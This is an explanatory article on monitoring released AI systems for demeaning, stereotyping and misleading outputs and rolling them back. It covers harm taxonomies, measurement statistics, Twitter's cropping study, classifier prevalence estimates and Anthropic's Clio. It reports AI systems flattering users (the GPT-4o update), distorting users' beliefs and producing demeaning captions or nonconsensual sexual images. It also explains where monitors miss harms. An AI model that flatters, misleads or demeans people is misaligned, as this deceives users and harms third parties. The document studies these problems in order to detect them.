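# Monitoring released AI systems and rolling them back when they demean, misrepresent or mislead people

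## Why a system with a low error rate can still do serious harm

Post-release monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means collecting and studying evidence about what an AI product does once people outside the company that built it are using it. One response to that evidence is a rollback, in which the developer replaces the current version with an earlier one. Software companies have long reversed bad updates, usually because something crashed or ran slowly, but with AI products the reason is often different. Chatbots, image generators and photo organisers have insulted people, stereotyped them, put them in sexual pictures, flattered them and misled them, and developers have had to change or remove products that had done well in testing.

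Much of that testing measures an error rate, the share of outputs that a test counts as wrong. This rate usually weights every mistake equally, and it leaves out harm that involves no mistake.

### Models, systems and features

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the terms "model" and "system" badly confused. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes in requests and delivers results. Similarly, under *Recital 97* of the European Union's AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

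ChatGPT is a system in this sense. Its users use a model together with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), filters, default settings and a screen to type into. A feature is one function that the developer can switch off while the rest of the system keeps running. In July 2026, Meta removed a feature that generated images from public Instagram accounts, three days after launching it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

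A developer can change how a released system behaves without retraining its model. Anthropic made three such changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March and April 2026. It lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. It set the software to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn of that session. It also added a limit on answer length to the system prompt. Users complained that the product had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to these changes, and the company had reversed or fixed all three by April 20. The damage here was to computer code, but settings, software and instructions also govern how a system treats people.

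Not everyone who runs a system can change all of it. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, distinguish companies that provide models from those that build products on them, and give the example of the payments company Klarna, whose assistant uses OpenAI's models. A company in that position can rewrite its own instructions and filters, but the model's parameters belong to the developer. The developer, in turn, can't change copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

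Changing one layer of a system may also leave the problem in another. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures for users. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change.

### The life of an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company prepared new versions of a chatbot model for release. OpenAI started from a base model and trained it on good answers written by people or other models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers, reward signals scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The signals included whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The weight given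 to each signal shaped how the finished model behaved.

Offline evaluations then test the candidate on prepared sets of tasks in mathematics, programming and conversation. Expert staff also talk to it and judge, partly by feel, whether it seems helpful and respectful. Some safety evaluations can block a launch, but in early 2025 these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track overall progress than to block a release, though it promised to start treating such behaviour as a reason not to launch.

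Developers next run an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. The company compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. If the results look good, everyone gets the update, sometimes through a staged release, which gives it to growing groups of users so that problems can appear before everyone has it.

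Monitoring continues after release, through complaints, ratings and the developer's own measurements. A developer that finds a problem can patch the system, for instance by blocking a word or changing the system prompt, or roll it back to an earlier version. It can also restrict a feature to fewer people, places or uses, or withdraw it for everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o and tried it with some users, but began rolling it back three days after full release because the model had started to flatter people.

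In this process, the company consults employees and users. A woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to an image generator is neither, so she has no way to send the company a thumbs-down rating.

### Four kinds of harm

**Allocative harm** is the unfair denial of a good or an opportunity. A bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women causes it.

**Quality-of-service harm** occurs when a product works worse for some groups than for others. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, cites a study of speech recognition in which the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. People whose speech the software gets wrong have to repeat themselves or change how they talk.

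**Representational harm** comes from the way a system depicts, labels, stereotypes or demeans a person or group, or leaves them out. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, mention image taggers that systematically label pictures of female doctors "nurse". The label repeats an old belief about who can be a doctor, though nobody directly loses a job because of it.

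**Harm to dignity** means treating a person as less than an equal, or as material for other people's use. An image generator does this when it turns a woman's holiday photo into a sexual picture at the request of a man she knows. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) defines it instead as a perceived loss of value or disrespect toward an individual or group, with consequences such as withdrawal from other people and public stigma.

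Researchers classify these harms differently. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes that work on generative systems often counts quality of service, stereotyping and denigration as representational harms. Shelby and colleagues treat quality of service as a separate category and count loss of dignity among interpersonal harms, along with harassment and invasions of privacy. Katzman and colleagues reserve "representational" for harm to the standing of a whole social group, which affects all its members whether or not they see the picture. On that view, the woman in the altered holiday photograph has suffered an individual harm, and there is also a representational harm if the system does this mostly to women.

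One event can easily involve several kinds of harm, and one kind can lead to another. Raman and colleagues describe speech recognition that works worse for some speakers and is used to produce courtroom transcripts. The poor service to those speakers leads to errors in the official record, which may affect a judgment.

The distinction between allocative and representational harm dates from December 2017, when Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, set it out in "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, a leading machine-learning meeting. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes her definitions of both. Allocative harm occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". She said representational harm comes from systems that help to keep some groups in a lower position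 because of who they are, whether or not anyone is denied a resource. One of her examples was Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas.

The lecture drew on joint work. Crawford's own list of publications includes a 2017 paper with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, "The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning", which they presented at SIGCIS, a conference on the history of computing. Later researchers usually credit the distinction between allocative and representational harms to that paper. They include Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, and Katzman and colleagues, who include Barocas and Wallach.

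Crawford also explained why engineers had paid more attention to harms of allocation than to harms of representation. *Bias I*, an online tutorial by greentfrapp, reproduces a slide in which she described harms of allocation as immediate and easy to quantify, and harms of representation as long-term, diffuse and difficult to formalise. A bank can count the mortgages it refused to women and compare them with those it refused to men, but there is no comparable record of insults.

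### One billion photographs

Even when someone counts the errors, the error rate can be a poor measure of harm. Suppose a photo tagger labels one billion photographs and gets 99.9% of them right. It makes one million errors. Most are trivial, such as labelling a spaniel as a terrier or a lake as the sea, but in 100 of them it labels a person as an animal.

If the developer removes all 100 of these errors, the tagger still makes 999,900 others. Its accuracy rises by 100 in a billion, or 0.00001 percentage points, which is too little for a team tracking accuracy to notice.

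The error rate can also fall while harm increases. For example, an update could correct the breed labels on 1,000 dogs but also cause the system to label another 100 people as animals.

| Version | All errors | People labelled as animals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tagger | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.90000% |
| Update that removes the animal labels | 999,900 | 0 | 99.90001% |
| Update that corrects dog breeds | 999,100 | 200 | 99.90009% |

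A team that chose by accuracy alone would release the update that doubles the number of people labelled as animals.

In practice the team would not have these figures, because nobody checks a billion labels by hand. If it checked a random sample of one million, the sample would contain 0.1 demeaning labels on average, so about nine times in ten it would contain none. Chance variation in the measured accuracy (its standard error) would be around 0.003 percentage points, about 300 times the improvement the team is looking for.

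Breaking the results down by group, the usual way to find quality-of-service harm, helps only a little here. If all 100 errors affected one ethnic group that appears in ten million of the photographs, correcting the errors would raise that group's accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. That is a hundred times the overall change but still too small to notice on a chart.

Halving every type of error would leave 50 people labelled as animals instead of 100. That would be progress, but the remaining 50 errors would still matter to the people in the pictures, and one screenshot is enough to make such a label public.

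The team could instead give the errors different weights. If it counted each animal label as 10,000 ordinary mistakes, the 100 labels would make up half of the weighted total, and removing them would become the most urgent job. But the figure of 10,000 doesn't come from a test. Somebody has to decide how much worse it is to call a person an animal than to call a spaniel a terrier. They have to do so before the labels appear, or at least know to look for them.

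### Harm without any error

Giving some errors more weight than others does not help when a system does harm without making errors. Katzman and colleagues describe image taggers that tend to give men labels about their professions and women labels about their looks. Each label may be correct. If so, a reviewer checking the pictures one at a time would pass them all, and would see the stereotype only by comparing the labels for men with those for women.

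Monitoring can also miss flattery, because the person it misleads may enjoy it. If a chatbot praises a poor business plan, the user may give the response a thumbs-up, and the developer will then count it as a success.

In other cases the system does exactly what its user asked and the harm falls on a third person. Someone asks an image generator for a sexual picture of a colleague and gets a convincing one. The user is satisfied, and by the usual standards of image generation the picture is better than one with a blurred face or a distorted body. A more capable model would do more damage. The colleague took no part in the exchange and may learn of the picture only after other people have seen it.

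In The Straits Times' account, critics of Meta's Instagram feature objected that Meta had turned it on automatically, not that the pictures were poor. People had to opt out to keep others from using their images. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and other media professionals, said that only "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" would be acceptable.

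## How harms to dignity and representation are defined and measured

A developer has to decide what makes an answer demeaning before it can count demeaning answers. In *Position*, a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) compare this task to measuring ideology or media bias. Social scientists have measured such concepts for over fifty years, although nobody can observe them directly and people disagree about their meaning. The paper adapts a four-level procedure from the social sciences.

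Its main example is text that demeans social groups. This starts as a *background concept*, a loose collection of everything people might mean by the phrase. The developer narrows it to a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition that names the groups it covers (perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and the signs to look for. Research in linguistics and psychology suggests some signs, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The developer can count how often each sign occurs in an answer and add up the counts. The developer then builds a *measurement instrument*, such as a set of instructions for human annotators or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), and applies it to a sample of answers to get the *measurements*.

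The developer also has to choose its annotators. Sociolinguists are trained to spot the patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. All of them need definitions, examples and counterexamples, as well as a pilot round to find instructions that people interpret differently.

Many test-makers build a test without first defining precisely what it should measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers but defined a stereotype only in broad terms. Wallach and colleagues point out that each worker then had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* examined three measures of stereotyping and found that their methods and scales were incomparable. One counts the words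 that distinguish descriptions of one group from those of another, while another compares how positive or negative the answers are, so a system can improve on one without improving on the other. According to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), vague definitions also lead to ineffective fixes, because it is hard to tell which harm a fix should reduce.

### Types of representational harm

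Katzman and colleagues divide the representational harms of image taggers into four types. Reifying a social group means presenting it as a natural category that anyone can see, as software does when it assigns one of two genders to every face. Stereotyping a group means repeating over-general beliefs about it. Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect, and erasing it means leaving out the group or things that matter to it. Any of these harms can appear in a single case or only as a pattern across many cases.

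| Type | Visible in one case | Visible only across many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | A list of available tags that includes races | Gender tags that vary with the length of people's hair |
| Stereotyping | The tag "girly" on a photograph | More tags about professions for men than for other people |
| Demeaning | A racial slur | The tag "beautiful" more often on white people than on others |
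| Erasing | No "person" tag on somebody wearing a hijab | Specific names for foods from the Global North, but only "food" for those from the Global South |

These four types concern groups. Katzman and colleagues add a harm to individuals, which occurs when a system assigns people a gender or race without letting them identify themselves.

Sexual images made without consent also harm individuals, and they are harder to count than slurs. An annotator can see that an image is sexual, and may recognise a real person in it, but can't tell from the image whether that person consented. The developer has to ask them, or treat every sexual image of a recognisable person as a violation unless there is proof of consent.

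Reducing one type of harm can increase another. If a developer deletes the tags for a religion's clothing so that its system can't misapply them, the system erases the religion instead. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities. Giving every group the same distribution of tags reduces stereotyping but may hide real differences in people's lives. Google's Gemini had a related problem with its images of people in 2024. A developer that tracks only one type of harm may therefore see its score improve while its system does more harm of another type.

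### Seven captions or 613

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, applied these types to software that describes a picture in one sentence. They developed their measurement methods using VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time. One method is to count the captions that contain a demeaning word.

One study used lists of demeaning words to count demeaning captions, but many words have several senses, only some of them insulting. In the same 14,560 captions, the study found 7 demeaning ones when it counted a word only if all its senses were on the lists, 28 when it went by each word's most common sense, and 613 when any insulting sense was enough.

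Word lists also miss insults made of ordinary words. Wang and colleagues searched separately for captions that called Black people animals, Black men "boys" or women "girls", or that wrongly mentioned a weapon in a picture of a Black person. They found 45 such captions in the same set, most commonly ones that called women "girls". This search needs more data than a word list because it depends on who is in the picture: "girl" is appropriate for a child.

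Wallach and colleagues describe several ways a developer can check whether its score measures the right thing. A coworker might notice that the list of signs leaves out common slurs. Members of the affected groups might point out signs that outsiders missed, such as calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Annotators and a classifier that use the same definition should reach similar results. The score also shouldn't just track hostile language, since an angry complaint about a late parcel doesn't demean a social group. Demeaning text is a common source of user complaints, so the developer can also check whether its measurements are consistent with those complaints.

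The last check is on how the developer uses the score. Using it to suppress demeaning text may also block a disabled person's request for help writing about her own life.

*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms Caused by LLM-Based Systems* reports interviews with 12 people whose job is to evaluate products built on large language models. They were often unable to use public instruments for measuring representational harms. Some instruments did not measure what they wanted to know, and practical or institutional barriers kept them from using others that might have helped.

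### One output or many

A moderator who knows the context can judge a slur from a single answer. To find out whether an image generator tends to draw doctors as men, she needs many pictures made from the same request, a label for each doctor's apparent gender and a standard for comparison. If the standard is that half should be women, ten pictures that all show men would be strong evidence of a problem, since a generator that drew men and women equally often would produce that result about once in a thousand tries. If the generator draws men 55% of the time, she needs several hundred pictures to be reasonably sure that it favors them.

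People can also dispute the standard. The developer might choose equal shares of men and women, the actual share of women among doctors, or the share of women among doctors in the training data.

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in fiction. They asked 23 recent language models, in ten languages, for short stories about a character with one given attribute, such as a religion or an income level. Each story took place in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. They then used other models to extract the characters' remaining attributes from the roughly 650,000 stories.

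The researchers kept statistically significant pairs of attributes in which one attribute was at least twice as common among characters with the other as among all characters. They call this ratio the lift. If 4% of all characters worked in finance but 10% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.5.

They found 1,580 such pairs. Many were harmless, such as being old and being retired, but human raters judged about 15% harmful. Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairs. Non-binary characters tended to work in the arts in stories from all 23 models, and Jewish characters tended to work in finance in stories from 12 models. About half of the harmful patterns appeared in at most two of a model's ten languages, so a test in English alone would miss many of them.

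Leading models score nearly perfectly on BBQ, an older question-and-answer test of bias; Claude Opus, for example, scored 99.7%. But a model can evidently pick the unprejudiced answer in a test and still repeat the prejudice when it writes a story.

### The gap between groups

A common measure of unequal treatment is the gap in rates:

gap = P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b)

Here Y is 1 if an output has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A is the group of the person the output is about, and a and b are the two groups being compared. P(Y = 1 | A = a) is therefore the share of outputs about group a that have the feature. If a tagger calls 30% of white people "beautiful" and 20% of Black people, the gap is 10 percentage points. Some researchers instead divide one rate by the other, which here gives 20/30, or 0.67.

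Either calculation requires a group label for every person. Guessing the labels from people's appearance repeats what Katzman and colleagues call reifying.

### Twitter's cropping study

In 2018, Twitter began using a machine-learning system to crop preview images in people's timelines. The model had learned from records of eye movements to predict saliency, meaning how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. The software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

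In September 2020, users posted examples in which Twitter's image-cropping system seemed to favor white faces. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes two of them. The preview of a Zoom call photo showed a white man but not his Black colleague, and the preview of a picture of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell showed McConnell. Other users complained that previews focused on women's chests or legs.

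Twitter tested its image-cropping system for bias before introducing it. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company put two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. It found no racial or gender bias. But with 200 trials the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the test would miss a true split of 54 to 46 about four times in five.

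Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They collected 4,073 photographs of celebrities, labelled by gender and ethnicity, and formed groups of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they drew one photograph at random from each group, placed the two side by side and recorded which one the model favoured. They did this 10,000 times per pair of groups, which cut the margin of error to 1 percentage point.

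Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports its main results as differences from an even split. The table converts these differences into shares and ratios.

| Comparison | Share of crops | Lower share divided by higher |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% women, 42% men | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | 54% white, 46% Black | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | 57% white, 43% Black | 0.75 |
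| White and Black men | 52% white, 48% Black | 0.92 |

The widest difference was between white women and Black men, with 63.5% of crops going to the white women.

Yee and colleagues defined unequal treatment as a ratio at or below 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is the amount of inequality the tester will tolerate. Raman and colleagues mention a possible target in which one group's rate is at least 80% of the other's, which corresponds to an ε of 0.2. By that standard, the system treated men and women unequally, as well as white and Black women, but the overall comparison of white and Black people would pass. With an ε of 0.1, it would fail. Choosing ε requires a judgment about how much inequality is acceptable, which more data can't settle.

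The racial gap also depended on how the researchers presented the photographs. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and the preference for women over men remained. Yee and colleagues tentatively suggest that lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds of most of the photographs. An outsider's small test with white backgrounds had favoured Black faces.

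The rule for choosing a crop was part of the problem. The software always picked the highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in score between two faces could decide who appeared in the preview. Everyone who uploaded the same picture got the same crop, so the crop of a popular picture spread widely.

Yee and colleagues examined the complaints about women's bodies by checking crops of 100 photographs of men and 100 of women. In each group, at most three crops missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, however, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, tested 336 full-length photographs of women posing in front of walls of logos at red-carpet events, because the complaints had involved pictures like these. Twitter's software focused the crop on the body in 138 of them (41%), and the rate ranged from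 19% to 79% across albums.

Both teams concluded that text and logos had drawn the crop away from the face. Neither figure is an estimate for Twitter as a whole, which would require a random sample of uploaded pictures. Prabhu and colleagues show that the fault was common in one kind of picture that users posted, although it had hardly appeared in a general sample of celebrities.

Yee and colleagues thought that even a perfect score would not have solved the problem. If a picture shows two people and the preview keeps only the lighter-skinned one, viewers will interpret that differently depending on whether the post is about software engineers or criminals. A woman whose head is cropped out of a preview isn't helped by the fact that the model centered the crop on a logo, and her followers don't know that it did. Measuring the gap also doesn't settle whether people should control how their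 own pictures appear. In *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*, Gebru and Denton (2024) argue more broadly that fairness measures help with only a narrow part of the harm that computer vision can do, and that developers should consider not building some systems at all.

Yee and colleagues considered choosing the centre of the crop at random from high-scoring points, or letting users pick it, but they preferred to avoid cropping where possible. In March 2021 Twitter began testing previews that showed photographs of standard proportions in full, and in May it introduced them for everyone. Users could now also see how a picture would look before posting it. Twitter concluded that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people".

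### Frequency times severity

A gap between groups doesn't tell a developer how bad the outputs are. If a chatbot insults every group equally often, the gap is zero. A second formula adds up the harm:

H = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

H is the expected harm, n is the number of error types, f is how often each type occurs (for example, per million answers), and s is the severity weight that somebody assigns to it. A weighting of this general form could have made the imaginary photo tagger's worst labels count.

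Suppose a chatbot produces 2,000 mild stereotypes and 10 slurs per million answers. An update would cut the stereotypes to 1,000 but raise the slurs to 20. If a mild stereotype has a weight of 1, whether to release the update depends on the weight given to a slur.

| Weight of one slur | Harm now | Harm after the update | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 2,000 | The update |
| 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Neither |
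| 200 | 4,000 | 5,000 | The current one |

Unless the developer asks others, the weight will be chosen by its own staff, who may be the same people who want to release the update. The developer could consult members of the groups that the slurs target, but they won't all suggest the same weight.

Adding up the harms also raises a moral objection. With any fixed weight, enough small improvements can make up for any number of grave insults. Many people would say that if a chatbot calls ten more people a racial slur, the company may not offset that with blander answers elsewhere. The developer can respect this view by setting a ceiling on slurs and using the formula only to compare versions that stay below it. Someone still has to choose a ceiling above zero, because no developer can promise that a chatbot will never produce a slur.

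A strict ceiling also has drawbacks. The easiest way to meet it is to block words or whole topics, and Wang and colleagues warn that word lists can erase groups, because some words are offensive only in certain contexts or when certain speakers use them.

The formula also works poorly for stereotypes that appear only across many outputs. One story about a Jewish banker may do no harm, so its severity is zero, and multiplying that by a million stories still gives zero. The developer has to assign a severity to the pattern instead.

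### When annotators disagree

Severity ratings usually come from panels. Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate, on a five-point scale, whether pairs of attributes reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each pair, and the researchers counted it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4.

If three of eight raters strongly agree that a pair is harmful and the other five are neutral, the median is neutral and the pair isn't counted as harmful. Those three may be the only raters who belong to the group in question, in which case the people with the most direct experience are outvoted. The researchers chose this rule to avoid overclaiming, and accept that it undercounts harm. All the raters were based in the UK, though the stories were in ten languages.

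Some disagreement among raters comes from unclear instructions or carelessness, and a developer can reduce it with better guidelines and training. But raters also have different views about what is demeaning, and a single average hides these differences. Reporting the spread of ratings, and the affected group's ratings separately, would at least show the developer which kind of disagreement it has.

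An automated judge is cheaper than a human panel. Le Jeune and colleagues also gave the rating task to the 23 models, whose ratings broadly agreed with the human ones (a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical order). But the models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. Models from different companies shared these tendencies, so a second company's model would be a weak check on the first. A developer that relied on such a judge would probably get too few warnings about stereotypes about immigrants.

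### Harm that leaves no trace in behaviour

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that definitions of representational harm should cover harm to what people think and feel as well as how they behave. A girl who asks for pictures of engineers and sees only men may decide that engineering isn't for her, without saying or doing anything that a researcher could record. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* distinguishes a system's acts from harms, which it defines as the real-world effects of those acts. On either account, a count of demeaning answers is at best an indirect measure of harm, because the same answer may hurt one reader badly and leave another indifferent.

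Chien and Danks set out requirements for measuring this wider set of harms, including the expertise needed, and warn that large language models are especially prone to cause such harms when nobody measures or mitigates them. Measuring these harms also matters in practice because a company that chooses between versions by comparing scores is unlikely to hold one back over a harm that has no score.

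Twitter is a partial exception. Complaints prompted its investigation after its own test had found nothing, and it gave up automatic cropping partly for reasons that can't be measured as a gap. But Twitter's users could see a bad crop for themselves, whereas someone who reads one story about a Jewish banker cannot know that 12 of 23 models favour such stories, and so has no reason to complain.

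## What developers can see from inside: logs, classifiers and user feedback

The company that runs a model can look for patterns that the reader of a single story cannot see, because all the model's outputs pass through its servers. For each conversation, it can log the user's messages, the model's answers, the time, the account, the versions of the model and system prompt, and any rating the user gave. It can use these logs to estimate the prevalence of a harm, which is the share of all outputs or conversations that show it.

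Monitoring typically starts with a sample of logged conversations. A classifier flags suspicious ones, and people review them. If the reviewers confirm too many cases, an alarm goes to someone who can act. A harm can be missed at any of these steps.

A developer's logs don't cover every use of its model. It gets no logs from copies that other people have downloaded, and its agreements with some business customers stop it from keeping their conversations. The tool that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its Claude models, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), excludes such customers.

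Logs also expire. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) traced a year of changes in Claude conversations. They had to use ones that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps those for longer, but people who give ratings may not be typical users. Logs also don't usually record a user's race or gender, so developers can't readily compare how their systems treat different groups.

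### Looking for one output in a million

Let p be the share of outputs that show a harm. If a reviewer reads n outputs chosen at random, the chance that she sees no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she needs that figure to be 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A reviewer needs about three million samples to find an output that occurs once in a million. Reviewing one a minute, eight hours a day, would take her 6,250 working days, or about 25 years. A service that produces 100 million outputs a day makes about 100 such outputs daily.

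She also can't estimate the rate from one case. She would need around 100 cases to estimate it to within about 20% either way, which means reading everything the service produced that day.

A reviewer can find harmful conversations sooner by looking in topics where they are likely. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. They found at least a moderate risk of this in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of use. If the reviewer samples some topics more heavily, she has to weight each topic's rate by its share of use to estimate the overall prevalence. She will also miss harms in topics nobody suspected.

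### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier can read far more than people can. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. Suppose a harm is present in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. One million conversations would give roughly these results:

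| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, or about 8%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases.

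A developer that simply counted flags would put the prevalence at 0.109%, about eleven times the true figure. It can correct for the classifier's errors with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here f is the share of conversations the classifier flags. In the example, p = (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00009 / 0.899 ≈ 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

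For rare harms, the correction depends heavily on a precise figure for specificity. The developer might estimate it by running the classifier on 10,000 conversations that people have judged harmless. On average the classifier would wrongly flag 10 of them, but by chance it could easily flag 5 or 15. The formula gives a prevalence of between 6 and 7 in 10,000 if it flags 5, and a negative number if it flags 15.

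Having people check the flags is more dependable. Reviewers would confirm the 90 real cases, but they wouldn't know how many the classifier had missed. Ten harmful conversations remain among the 998,910 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

Sensitivity may also be lower in practice than on a test set. OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or mixed in with ordinary talk. A classifier that reads one message at a time would miss many of these. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where its safeguards need strengthening.

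### Reviewers and alarms

At 100 million conversations a day, the classifier in the example would raise about 109,000 flags daily. If each took five minutes to check, the developer would need more than 1,100 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. A developer with a small team can check only a sample of the flags, or the highest-scoring ones.

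Reviewers also disagree. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether its models had responded well in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

Some outputs, such as a sexual image of a child, justify an alarm at the first confirmed case. For a mild stereotype, the developer is more likely to set a threshold for the rate. If it runs the example classifier on one million conversations a day, it gets 1,090 flags on a normal day, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 33 (one standard deviation). If the harm doubles, flags rise by only 90, to 1,180. An alarm set at three standard deviations above normal, a common choice in quality control, would miss about six such days in ten. But if people check the flags first and the alarm counts only confirmed cases, the count rises from 90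 to 180, and the same rule would almost never miss the increase.

There are no agreed thresholds for when to review or correct a released AI system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collected the views of people who monitor such systems. They wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger these steps, and one asked who could act on anything that was found.

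Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic sends suspicious groups of conversations to a few designated members of its Trust and Safety team, who may read flagged conversations and ban accounts. This process works when a user is the problem, but if the model itself tends to demean people, reports have to reach those who train it or write its system prompt.

Sometimes a warning has to reach someone outside the company, such as a parent. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that found a failure to warn parents.

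### What each signal misses

| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the users who gave ratings liked an answer | Harm to anyone else, and harm that users enjoy |
| Written complaints | Offences that users noticed and cared enough to report | Harm to people who don't know the system was involved |
| Patterns of use | How many people stop using the product | Why they stopped |
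| Classifier flags | Harms that the developer has already defined | New kinds of harm, and anything that depends on facts outside the conversation, such as consent |
| Random human review | Common problems that nobody predicted | Rare outputs, and patterns that appear only across many conversations |

Ratings are the easiest of these signals to collect, but they come only from the user. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude told users that their partners were "narcissistic" or "toxic", and no rating would show how that affected the partners.

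A user who feels insulted may close the window and never come back. In the log, this can look just like a short conversation in which the user got what they wanted. Surveys have their own bias. A practitioner told Rao and colleagues that users would mostly ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people would answer them. Silent departures make a system look better than it is, while surveys answered only by unhappy people make it look worse, and the developer has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

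Users can even give good ratings to conversations that harm them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even when the user had evidently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had let Claude make their decisions and then showed signs of regret, for instance after sending a message it had drafted. People seem to mark down the harms they notice. Platformer describes research that similarly found users gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed their behaviour, and trusted them more. OpenAI misjudged its flattering GPT-4o update partly because of user feedback like this.

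### Clio: finding patterns without reading conversations

A classifier needs a definition of what to look for. Anthropic built Clio partly to find problems that nobody had thought to define. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software turns the summaries into embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together) and uses these to group the summaries into clusters. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Staff browse the clusters on a map, which they can colour by features such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

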